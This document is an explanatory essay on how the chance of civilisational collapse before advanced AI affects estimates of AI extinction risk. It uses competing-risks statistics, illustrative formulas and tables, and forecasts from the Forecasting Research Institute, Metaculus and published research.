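# Civilisational collapse before advanced AI, and what it does to estimates of extinction risk

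## What is being claimed when collapse is said to pre-empt an AI catastrophe?

Civilisational collapse is a lasting worldwide loss of industry, trade and state capacity that people survive. A large nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might cause one. Collapse would affect the risk of extinction by artificial intelligence, although researchers who study the worst risks to humanity usually list the two separately and give each its own probability. Building an AI able to kill everyone would take a working industrial civilisation to make the chips, run the power stations and pay the engineers. If civilisation collapses before anyone builds such an AI, that catastrophe cannot happen, at least until the survivors have rebuilt enough to try again.

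Here, "advanced AI" means AI capable enough to cause human extinction. A collapse pre-empts an AI catastrophe if it comes before advanced AI and stops people from building it within the period considered, which in many forecasts ends in 2100.

1. Civilisation has some chance of collapsing within the period.
2. Some of that chance falls before anyone builds advanced AI.
3. People in a collapsed civilisation cannot build advanced AI before the period ends.
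4. AI can cause extinction only if somebody has built it.

So the unconditional chance of extinction by AI, which takes into account that civilisation might collapse first, is lower than the conditional chance, which assumes that it does not.

Take a 10% chance of collapse before advanced AI, and a 20% chance that AI causes extinction if no collapse comes first. Both figures are illustrative. Reading the vertical bar as "given", the sum is:

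P(extinction by AI) = P(no collapse) × P(extinction by AI | no collapse) + P(collapse) × P(extinction by AI | collapse)

= 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.18, or 18%.

The zero in the second line comes from premise 3, which is the easiest of the four to doubt. If survivors might rebuild within the period, the zero becomes a positive number. The total stays under 20% as long as AI is less dangerous after a collapse than it would have been without one. It is 20% if the danger is the same, and higher if a rebuilt civilisation would handle AI worse.

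How a collapse affects a risk estimate also depends on what the estimate is conditional on. *P(doom|AGI) is high*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concerns the chance of disaster given artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. An earlier collapse doesn't change that figure, but it lowers the chance that AGI arrives at all. A reader who wants the unconditional chance of disaster from AGI has to multiply the two. The 20% in the base case, by contrast, already includes futures in which civilisation continues but nobody builds advanced AI.

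### Three claims that are easy to confuse

If the premises are true, the estimate of AI risk must fall. In the base case it falls by a tenth, because the chance of collapse is a tenth.

Collapse can lower the chance of an AI catastrophe without lowering the total danger. AI risk falls from 20% to 18% here because civilisation has already collapsed in the futures that make up the difference. The chance of one disaster or the other is 10% + 18% = 28%, compared with 20% if collapse could not happen. The chance of a permanent disaster may still fall, depending on how often humanity recovers from collapse. If a share r of collapses is permanent, that chance is 18% + r × 10%, which is 20% if one collapse in five is permanent and 23% if half are. Pre-emption therefore lowers the chance of a permanent disaster only if a collapse is less likely to be permanent than AI is to cause extinction in a world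 that has not collapsed.

None of this counts the people who die in the collapse itself. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites one team's estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, because soot in the upper atmosphere would ruin harvests. Another team expects less soot and a milder outcome.

The third claim, that AI deserves less attention, does not follow from the argument without further premises. How to divide effort between two risks depends on how much the effort would reduce each of them, and we can learn very little about that from the difference between 18% and 20%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest in a footnote to *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophy paper on how humanity might survive the arrival of powerful AI, that people choosing a safety strategy may do better to consider the probability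 of doom given that strategy than the unconditional probability.

The arguments for giving AI less weight do not rely on pre-emption. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), reports one from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars and have seen no civilisation spreading among them, so some step between a lifeless star and such a civilisation must be extremely hard to pass. If that step still lies ahead of humanity, a runaway AI is a poor candidate for it, because an AI that took over its planet and expanded through space would be as visible as a civilisation that did the same. Amodei concluded that AI is less of a worry than people think, and that the risks arriving before it are more of one. One commenter objected that an AI could destroy a civilisation without expanding into space. Amodei's argument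 infers the size of each risk from the absence of visible civilisations, so it is independent of the 18% figure.

### What counts as collapse, and what counts as doom

Extinction is the death of all humans, though some forecasters also count any fall in population below 5,000. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), a standard work on these risks, gave an example in an interview with Andy Fitch: a disaster that damages the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever. A collapse from which people recover is neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe, however terrible it is.

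Forecasters need sharper lines than that, and they draw them in very different places. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people in April and May 2023, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, and asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Their definition covered extinction and also "unrecoverable collapse", which could take either of two forms:

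- global GDP stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, continuously for at least a million years, beginning before 2100; or
- the human population stays below 1 million continuously for at least a million years, beginning before 2100.

World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so the first test requires a fall of about 99% that lasts longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. Hardly any of the collapses that matter for pre-emption would meet this test. For example, a war that set industry back two centuries would rule out advanced AI before 2100 but would not count as a catastrophe under this definition.

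The median forecast was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. The first figure matches the base case only by coincidence, as participants were not told to assume that no collapse comes first. When they were asked instead for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year span before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%. The change of question made the sceptics' median about eight times as high and the concerned group's 1.6 times as high.

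Other thresholds are far lower. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed to call a disaster a global catastrophe if it killed 10 million people or caused $10 trillion in damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation, which funds work on such risks, sets the threshold at 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 million and 100 million people. Even the lowest estimate exceeds the first threshold, yet the world's factories kept running. Using a forecast of global catastrophe in this sense as the 10% in the base case would therefore count many events that would barely interrupt work on AI. A forecast of unrecoverable collapse would instead leave out nearly all the relevant events.

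"Doom" is an even looser term. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that people who quote a "p(doom)", their personal probability of an AI catastrophe, sometimes mean extinction and sometimes the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Cappelen and colleagues include extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of human autonomy, but exclude cases where AI holds political power and people still run their own lives. One definition in the post on doom given AGI is a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity and ends civilisation as we know it. Under definitions like that one, a collapse caused by AI counts towards the probability of AI doom, while the chance of an earlier collapse from another cause lowers that probability.

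### State risks, transition risks and risk factors

The size of the discount depends on how long advanced AI takes to arrive. This follows from the distinction between state risks and step risks, which EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. A large asteroid strike is slightly more likely by 2030 than by 2029, and the risk of nuclear war likewise accumulates for as long as states keep their arsenals. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes once, when people take a dangerous step, and delay does not in itself increase it. The usual example is building the first superintelligent AI.

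In the base case, the 10% is mostly state risk that accumulates during the wait, and the 20% is a transition risk at the end of it. A longer wait raises the 10% but doesn't automatically change the 20%, though how people use the time could raise or lower it. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the state risks of the years before AI to be low compared with the transition risk of AI itself. Someone who agrees with him, and who does not expect a very long wait, will expect pre-emption to reduce the AI figure only slightly.

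Ord's book adds the idea of a risk factor, a condition that raises the chance of existential catastrophe without causing it directly. His main example is war between great powers. He told Fitch that ruling it out for the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of all existential risk. This complicates the pre-emption claim, because such a war could either lower or raise the risk from AI. A war that destroyed industry would prevent anyone from building advanced AI for a long time, while a less destructive one would leave the laboratories intact and governments with less attention and trust to spare for making AI safe. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but expects it would badly weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats. The 20% in the base case must therefore be an average over peaceful futures and futures in which war has damaged civilisation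 without causing it to collapse.

### Who makes the argument

Few people seem to offer pre-emption as a separate reason for calm about AI. It appears mostly as one factor in larger estimates. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, for instance, include derailment by war and pandemic among the many obstacles in their forecast of transformative AI. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related argument, in which a shrinking population stalls innovation.

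The closest thing to an academic statement of this claim comes at the end of *AI Survival Stories*. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity might survive: the science proves too hard, governments ban the research, the AI turns out to have tolerable goals, or people reliably catch and disable systems whose goals are not tolerable. Doom requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of success given that the ones before it have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. They then mention that one could account for the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity by subtracting it from the overall probability of destruction and lowering the probabilities of the survival stories to match. They don't do this calculation, and they see no obvious reason why it would vindicate a strong optimist.

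If collapse stands in for destruction by other causes in the base case, there is a 28% chance of one disaster or the other. Subtracting the 10% chance of collapse leaves an 18% chance of AI catastrophe. Subtracting it instead from the 20% chance of AI catastrophe without collapse gives 10%, which is right only if every collapse strikes a world that AI would otherwise have destroyed.

Others mention the two dangers together without using one to discount the other. Axios reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about AI doom, calls it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which only compares the two probabilities. A respondent in *Quick polls on AGI doom*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, excludes from their answer any nuclear war or engineered pandemic that happens before AGI, though they worry about those too. This separates the causes, but we can't tell from it whether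 the respondent had lowered the chance of AGI arriving. Some surveys avoid most of the issue by design. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), forecasters answered many of the questions under specific scenarios of AI progress, and a scenario of rapid progress leaves little room for an earlier collapse.

Pre-emption also explains little of the disagreement between the concerned and the sceptical. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2023 project, lists four key drivers of the disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The list does not include an earlier collapse. The median probability that somebody would build AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains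 by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. That leaves roughly 10% for all the reasons such AI might not appear, including collapse, bans and technical dead ends.

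## How much can an earlier collapse lower the probability of extinction by AI?

Statisticians use the term "competing risks" for events that can rule each other out by happening first. Most of the theory comes from medicine, where a patient who dies of heart disease cannot later die of cancer. *Standard and competing risk analysis of the effect of albuminuria on cardiovascular and cancer mortality* (Feakins, McFadden and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to the 1760s, when Bernoulli and d'Alembert were working on how inoculation affects deaths from smallpox. D'Alembert's model had a single living state, which people left by dying either from the disease or from anything else, with a separate rate for each.

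The model also fits the pre-emption argument, with civilisation as the patient and AI and collapse as the two causes of death. The fit is imperfect because civilisation might recover from collapse.

### Two probabilities for the same cause

When risks compete, the hazard of an event is the chance per year that it happens, given that neither it nor any competing event has happened yet. Cumulative incidence is the probability that an event happens by a given date when other events may come first and prevent it. Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, stress that the cumulative incidence of one cause depends on the hazards of all of them. If more patients die of cancer in their sixties, fewer are left to die of heart disease in their seventies, even if the hazard of dying of heart disease stays the same.

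Cumulative incidence is the probability of an outcome from one cause when the other causes are also present. A different measure is the probability if the other causes were removed. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data in the Presence of Competing Risks*, estimated both for 16,237 people admitted to hospitals in Ontario with heart failure. Within five years, 36.8% had died of cardiovascular disease. With every other cause of death removed, the estimate was 43.0%. They calculated the second figure with the Kaplan–Meier method, which drops patients from the count when they die of something else and assumes that they would otherwise have fared like the patients who remain.

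An estimate of extinction risk from AI that assumes no earlier collapse corresponds to the 43.0%, and an unconditional estimate corresponds to the 36.8%. Both are valid, but people who compare two forecasts without checking whether each one assumes no collapse may see a disagreement where there is none.

The gap between the two probabilities grows with the competing danger. Feakins and colleagues followed 54,801 people with type 2 diabetes for up to nine years. Among those with protein in their urine, a sign of kidney damage, the estimated risk of dying of cancer was 10.7% with other causes of death removed and 8.6% with them present, which is a fifth lower. Among the rest, the estimates were 8.0% and 7.2%, a tenth lower. Patients with kidney damage were more likely to die of something else before cancer could kill them. The two kinds of estimate were similar for the first two or three years,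 and the gap then grew steadily.

"With other causes removed" is vague, because the answer can depend on how one removes them. Koller and colleagues give the example of a world without deaths from lung cancer. If a new chemotherapy had ended those deaths, heart disease would kill as many people as before, but if everyone had stopped smoking, it would kill fewer. Similarly, a world might avoid collapse because its governments made a lasting peace, or by luck while keeping its missiles, and AI might not be equally dangerous in both cases.

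The simplest approach is to assume independence, meaning that knowing the chance of one event would not help us estimate the chance of the other. Koller and colleagues warn that this assumption cannot be tested with data on competing risks and is often unrealistic in medicine. The assumption is no safer for AI and collapse, which may well share causes, but it gives a clear starting point.

### The formula for constant hazards

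Let a be the hazard of extinction by AI and c the hazard of collapse, both constant. The chance that neither event has happened by year t is e^(−(a+c)t). In the next short stretch of time, dt, AI causes extinction with probability a × dt. Adding up all these small chances from year 0 to year T gives

P(extinction by AI within T years) = ∫ a × e^(−(a+c)t) dt = a/(a+c) × (1 − e^(−(a+c)T)).

Koller and colleagues use the same formula for two causes of death. In it, 1 − e^(−(a+c)T) is the chance that either event happens within T years, and a/(a+c) is the chance that AI comes first. If collapse is impossible, c is zero and the formula becomes 1 − e^(−aT).

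Suppose the AI hazard is 1% a year, the collapse hazard is 0.5% a year, and the period is 75 years, about the rest of this century. These figures, like those in the base case, are illustrative.

- Without collapse: 1 − e^(−0.75) = 52.8%.
- With collapse: 2/3 × (1 − e^(−1.125)) = 45.0%.

The possibility of collapse therefore lowers the AI figure by 7.7 percentage points, or about 15%. With these hazards, collapse would have a 31.3% chance of happening within 75 years if an AI catastrophe could not happen first. Multiplying 52.8% by the remaining 68.7% overstates the reduction, giving 36.3%, because a collapse that would have come in year 60 does not prevent an AI catastrophe in year 30. The multiplication works in the base case only because the 10% there is limited to collapses that come before advanced AI.

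The length of the period makes a large difference:

| Period | Extinction by AI, collapse impossible | Extinction by AI, collapse possible | Proportional cut | Chance that collapse comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.5% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| 25 years | 22.1% | 20.8% | 5.8% | 10.4% |
| 75 years | 52.8% | 45.0% | 14.7% | 22.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Over a decade, the correction for an earlier collapse is much smaller than the uncertainty in any forecast of AI risk. It reaches a third only over an unlimited time horizon, because at these hazard rates there is a one-in-three chance that collapse comes before advanced AI.

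### How the arrival date of advanced AI changes the result

A constant hazard describes AI risk poorly, because the danger is zero until somebody builds advanced AI, and on the usual view much of it then comes at once, as a transition risk. *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Ismam, 2023) lets the hazards change over time. In a continuous-time Markov chain, the chance of moving from one state to another depends only on the present state, and a move can come at any moment. Ismam took Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk for the next 100 years and gave each risk a time pattern, chosen only for demonstration. The AI hazard doubled every five years, the climate hazard doubled every ten, and the hazard of nuclear war peaked around 2050.

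Nuclear war and climate change each start with Ord's probability of 1 in 1,000. Once the estimates allow for one catastrophe pre-empting another, nuclear war becomes slightly more probable than climate change, because more of its risk comes early in the century, when another catastrophe is less likely to have happened already. Likewise, the later most of the risk from AI falls, the more of it an earlier collapse can pre-empt.

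Fixing the date of advanced AI makes this easy to see. If it arrives in t years, carries a 20% risk of extinction if no collapse has come first, and does its damage at once, then

P(extinction by AI) = 20% × e^(−ct).

With the collapse hazard still at 0.5% a year, the results are:

| Advanced AI arrives in | Chance that collapse comes before it | Extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5% | 19.5% |
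| 21 years | 10.0% | 18.0% |
| 45 years | 20.1% | 16.0% |
| 75 years | 31.3% | 13.7% |

The second row is the base case: at this hazard, the chance of collapse reaches 10% if advanced AI is about 21 years away. Someone who expects advanced AI within five years can ignore pre-emption for most purposes. For someone who expects it in the 2070s, pre-emption removes a fifth of the risk, which is enough to be worth including.

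Nobody knows the date, so a forecaster can calculate the figure for each possible date and average the results, weighted by probability. If the date is equally likely to be 5 or 45 years away, the average is 17.7%.

Uncertainty about the collapse hazard also lowers the discount. A commenter on Ismam's post noted that Ord's estimates already allow for not knowing the true rates, so a model that turns each estimate into a single known rate makes risk build up too fast. Suppose the collapse hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9% a year, which still averages 0.5%. The chance of avoiding collapse over 45 years then rises from 79.9% to 81.1%, and the AI figure rises only slightly, from 16.0% to 16.2%. Both rise because several decades without a collapse are some evidence that the hazard was low all along.

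### The upper bound

In every row of the first table, the cut is no larger than the chance that collapse comes first. This holds for any pattern of hazards, so long as the two risks are independent. Let A be the year in which AI would cause extinction if nothing prevented it, and C the year in which civilisation would collapse if AI did not get in first. Then

proportional cut = P(C < A | A ≤ T) ≤ P(C < A and C ≤ T).

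This is because the cut depends only on the histories in which AI would kill everyone by year T if collapse did not intervene. It is the share of these histories in which collapse comes first. Collapse must happen before the AI catastrophe in these histories, so it has only part of the T years in which to occur, whereas in all the others it has the full T years. Independence means that collapse is equally likely in both groups over the same period. The share of all histories in which collapse comes first must therefore be at least as large as the cut.

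The heart-failure figures illustrate the bound, since the Kaplan–Meier method assumes independence. The drop from 43.0% to 36.8% is a relative reduction of 14%, which is less than the 26% of patients (4,245 of 16,237) who died of something other than cardiovascular disease.

The bound is useful because it requires little information. Pre-emption can halve an estimate of extinction risk from AI only if collapse has at least an even chance of coming first. If the hazard of collapse is 0.5% a year and advanced AI arrives on a fixed date, that date would have to be about 139 years away. In the 2023 forecasting project, pre-emption could lower the concerned group's 20% estimate to the sceptics' 0.12% only if collapse had a 99.4% chance of coming first and the 20% estimate assumed no earlier collapse.

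Ord's estimates give a less extreme example. Ismam treats each one as the probability of that risk with the others removed, including 10% for AI and about 3.3% for engineered pandemics. The risks combined come to 17.8% over the century, or 8.7% without AI. If the risks are independent, the others cannot lower the 10% for AI below 9.1%. But the estimates cover only existential catastrophes, so a full calculation would also have to include collapses from which people recover.

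The bound can fail if earlier collapse and AI risk are not independent. If the futures most prone to collapse were also the ones in which AI would have been most dangerous, collapse would remove a larger fraction of AI catastrophes than the fraction of futures in which it occurs.

### A smaller AI figure is not a safer world

Over the five years, the heart-failure patients who also had cancer had a lower incidence of cardiac death than the others. When Austin and colleagues compared patients who were still alive, those with cancer were dying of heart disease at practically the same rate as the rest (the ratio was 0.96, statistically indistinguishable from 1), but of other causes at a rate 85% higher. The lower incidence of cardiac death therefore doesn't show that cancer protects the heart.

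The statistician Paul Allison produced the same illusion in a post for Statistical Horizons. He simulated 10,000 cases in which either of two events could happen first. One factor raised the hazard of event A but didn't affect that of event B, and another did the reverse. When he used a standard method based on cumulative incidence, each factor appeared to protect against the event it didn't affect. Allison concluded that such methods are good for predicting events but bad for identifying their causes. Pre-emption lowers the predicted chance of extinction by AI in the same way. In the base case, the possibility that civilisation will collapse before anyone builds advanced AI doesn't make advanced AI any safer.

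For the same reason, reducing one risk can make another look bigger. Koller and colleagues describe an imaginary drug trial in which a treatment halves the hazard of the main disease but does not affect the hazard of other causes of death. More patients die of other causes because they live long enough to do so. Similarly, halving the AI hazard in the 75-year example from 1% to 0.5% a year lowers the chance of extinction by AI from 45.0% to 26.4%, but raises the chance that collapse comes first from 22.5% to 26.4%. The hazard of collapse has not changed, and the chance of one disaster or the other has fallen from 67.5% to 52.8%.

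To judge whether the possibility of collapse makes the world safer, one has to decide which outcome to count. In the base case, suppose that one in a hundred of the disasters in the 10% turns out to kill everyone directly, through famine after a nuclear war, for example. (Strictly, such a disaster is an extinction and not a collapse.) The chance of extinction from either cause is then

18% + 1% × 10% = 18.1%,

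compared with 20% if collapse could not happen. By this measure the possibility of collapse does make the world slightly safer, even though the chance of one disaster or the other is higher.

| | Collapse impossible | 10% chance of collapse before advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI | 20% | 18% |
| Extinction from either cause | 20% | 18.1% |
| Collapse or extinction by AI | 20% | 28% |

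One could also count expected deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a 20% chance of extinction means 1.6 billion expected deaths. An 18.1% chance means about 1.45 billion, plus the deaths in collapses that some people survive, which have a probability of 9.9%. If such a collapse kills 5 billion people, as one team estimated for a war between Russia and the United States, it adds about 0.5 billion expected deaths, for a total of 1.94 billion. Expected deaths go up whenever the average collapse with survivors kills more than about 1.5 billion people. This count leaves out everyone who might have been born later, so people who give great weight to future generations will care more about the extinction row in the table.

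Some people may prefer to use the cumulative risk of an existential catastrophe, the measure defined in EA Forum's *Total existential risk*. In the base case, this risk is between 18.1% and 28%, depending on how many collapses are permanent.

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they combine several outcomes into one. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis*, a review of how to report clinical trials, recommends analysing each component separately as well as the combined outcome. A forecaster could likewise give one probability for extinction by AI, one for collapse and one for either.

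Adding the risk of collapse to the risk from AI also changes whether a later arrival looks safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) is about whether people who want to minimise total existential risk should prefer superintelligent AI to come soon or far in the future. Suppose that the hazard of collapse stays at 0.5% a year after a safe arrival. The chance of one disaster or the other within 75 years is then 45.0%, whether advanced AI arrives in 5 years or in 45. This is because the world has a 68.7% chance of avoiding collapse throughout and an 80% chance that AI turns out not to be lethal, which together give a 55.0% chance of avoiding both disasters. The 40-year delay lowers the risk from AI from 19.5% to 16.0%, but raises the risk from collapse by the same 3.5 percentage points. The date affects the total only if something else changes with it. For example, people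 might use the extra years to make AI safer, or a safe AI might reduce the danger of war.

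## How likely is collapse before advanced AI arrives?

If the risk of collapse is 0.5% a year, the possibility that collapse comes first hardly changes the risk from an AI that arrives in five years, but it removes about a fifth of the risk from one that arrives in 45. Forecasters have estimated both the risk of collapse and the date advanced AI will arrive, but few have forecast collapse itself. Most have instead estimated how likely it is that a tenth of humanity, or some other very large number of people, will die within a few years.

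### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast disasters as far ahead as 2100. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions up to two years ahead. The rest were experts in fields that bear on these risks. Participants made their own forecasts, argued about them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts. Nobody will be able to check a forecast for 2100 for decades, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly guessing what the other participants will forecast, as Rose Hadshar explains in a write-up with the institute.

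The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These were the superforecasters' median forecasts:

| Cause of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |

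The institute left engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because some of its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. In its survey afterwards, the superforecasters gave them a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 1% for natural pathogens.

The experts were more pessimistic. Their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

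These totals include catastrophes that AI causes, which cannot pre-empt an AI catastrophe. Subtracting the AI row from the bottom row leaves the superforecasters with about 0.8% by 2030, 3.1% by 2050 and 6.9% by 2100. These figures are rough because medians don't subtract exactly. The AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. Subtracting that from the experts' 20% total leaves 8%, which is rougher still because the 20% comes from experts of every kind. The superforecasters and experts were close on the dangers that could pre-empt AI, at about 7% and 8% by 2100, or roughly 0.1% a year. This fits the institute's finding that the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

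A death toll of 10% also falls short of collapse. The Second World War killed about 80 million people, between 3% and 4% of the world's population, and the governments fighting it developed the first electronic computers. A disease that killed a tenth of humanity evenly across the world would leave power stations and chip factories standing, and the survivors might have them running again within a few years. A nuclear war with the same toll, concentrated in the industrial cities of America, Europe and China, would come much closer to what pre-emption requires. The threshold could also miss some collapses, since an industrial decline spread over several decades might never kill a tenth of humanity in any five years. Still, if sudden disasters are the main danger, 0.1% a year is a reasonable upper limit on the probability these forecasters gave to collapse.

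Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *#200*) that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers might be too high or too low. One commenter on the announcement pointed to a survey in which the institute asked members of the public about extinction. Those who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities.

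The sample also matters. Of the experts, 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either group's forecasts.

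The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, eight months after Russia invaded Ukraine and one month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They record what careful people thought at the time, and the AI row is probably the most out of date.

### War and disease since 2022

Two years later, the institute surveyed a larger group of specialists about nuclear weapons again. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of the American public said 10%.

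Ten million people is about one in 800 of the world's population, so this threshold is some 80 times lower than the tournament's. Yet the superforecasters' 1% works out at about 0.05% a year, and the tournament's superforecasters had given 0.05% to 0.06% a year for a nuclear war that killed 80 times as many. Both estimates can be right only if nearly every nuclear war that kills ten million people also reaches the higher threshold. The participants and dates differed, so no forecaster necessarily contradicted themselves. But the comparison suggests that, at this level, forecasters don't adjust their estimates much for the size of the disaster.

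The experts' 5% works out at about 0.24% a year. They thought the risk would depend heavily on events in the next few years. The median participant would triple the estimate if Russia and NATO fought. The median expert would roughly double it if China invaded Taiwan and raise it by half if Iran acquired nuclear weapons, and gave each of these two events a 25% chance of happening by 2030. Participants also thought six feasible policies, including a crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states, would together about halve the risk.

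Older surveys of experts produced higher figures, mostly because they asked about smaller events. In 2005 a survey for Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists about a nuclear attack of any kind within ten years, and the median answer was 20%. No attack occurred, which doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since a one-in-five event usually doesn't happen. But its rate of 2.2% a year covers any nuclear attack, so it isn't an estimate of the risk of collapse. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from its users, gave a 28% chance in mid-2025 that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon as an act of war by 2050. That is consistent with the superforecasters' 1.83% only if most such detonations would stop well short of a general exchange. The main uncertainty is therefore how often a first use would escalate, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) has run a pilot study of how far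 skilled forecasters and specialists agree about it.

Forecasts of pandemics use even lower thresholds. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% a year if AI systems came to match expert virologists at certain laboratory problems. Covid-19 killed at least 7 million people without stopping AI research. For example, OpenAI published GPT-3, then its largest language model, in May 2020. Only a small part of the 1.5% can therefore count towards collapse, and nobody in the survey estimated how small.

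Metaculus users are far more pessimistic than the superforecasters about disasters as a whole. The user Tamay (2018) asked them whether the world's population would fall by at least 10% within a five-year period before 2100. In August 2025, the median forecast among 398 forecasters was 35%, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 10% to 60%.

In companion questions, forecasters estimate how likely each cause is to be responsible if such a catastrophe occurs. The estimate for AI in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* was 25% in June 2026. A year earlier, the Metaculus estimate for nuclear war was 22%, and in early 2025 the estimate for biotechnology and engineered organisms, from Tamay's question, was 27%. In October 2025 the estimates were 9% for natural pandemics, 10% for climate change or geoengineering, and 20.6% for "other risks", a category Tamay added in 2021. The estimates add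 up to about 114% because different people answered each question at different times.

If AI would cause a quarter of these catastrophes, the chance of one from some other cause by 2100 is about 0.75 × 35% = 26%, or 0.4% a year, which is four times the figure from the tournament. There are reasons to discount this estimate: anybody can join Metaculus, a question that closes in 2100 offers little reward for care, and those who answer it may be the people who worry most. In September 2023, Metaculus forecasts weighted towards users with the best records put the chance of nuclear war killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at only 2.9%. The unweighted answers imply 22% of 35%, or 7.7%.

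### Arguments for much higher odds

Some writers think collapse is close to the default outcome, through mechanisms that surveys about bombs and viruses would not cover.

The oldest of these arguments comes from *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It describes World3, a computer model linking population, food, industry, pollution and a finite stock of resources. In the model's standard run, people use up the easily reached ores and fuels first. Extracting the rest takes a growing share of investment, until too little remains to replace worn-out machinery. Industrial output then falls, farming and medical care decline with it, and population falls some years later.

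Arjuna Nebel and colleagues recalibrated the model in 2023 to fit newer data. It still produced overshoot and collapse, but the peaks were higher and came a few years later, with decline starting within about a decade. If they are right, industry will begin to shrink around the time many people expect advanced AI.

All the data come from the years of growth, when World3's pessimistic and optimistic scenarios look much alike. Gaya Herrington, who compared the model with the record in 2021, found that the two best-fitting scenarios were one that ends in collapse and one in which new technology softens the decline. Nebel and colleagues warn that the model's relationships may not hold once decline sets in. Economists such as William Nordhaus have objected since the 1970s that World3 doesn't properly account for prices, even though a rise in the price of a metal gives manufacturers a reason to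 use less of it or find a substitute. A shrinking economy can also still build data centres if governments and companies want them badly enough. The recalibration is some reason to take an industrial peak seriously, but it is weak evidence for a date and weaker evidence that the fall would be steep enough to stop work on AI.

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, argues from history instead. *Goliath's Curse* (2025) covers more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. Kemp's "Goliaths" are societies that a few people dominate by controlling things such as stored grain and weapons. As elites take more and compete with one another for status, they impoverish everyone else and corrupt the institutions, which leaves the state fragile. A drought, an invasion or an epidemic then brings down a society that might once have survived it. Today's Goliath is global and has nuclear weapons.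 Kemp thinks it will most likely destroy itself but declines to say when.

Kemp's argument is hard to use here because it gives no date, but his earlier work allows a guess. In a 2019 article for the BBC, he put the average lifespan of ancient civilisations at 336 years. Treated as a constant hazard, that is about 0.3% a year, which is close to the Metaculus figure and far lower than a prediction of collapse within a decade or two would imply. The calculation is crude, and Kemp would say that the modern world is more fragile than Rome was. Others would say it is less fragile. Most ancient collapses ended a state or dynasty in one region, and the survivors kept their tools and crops. A rich world with many governments and thousands of universities may be harder to set back. Kemp also counts AI among the possible causes of global collapse, so only part of the danger he describes would come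 before advanced AI.

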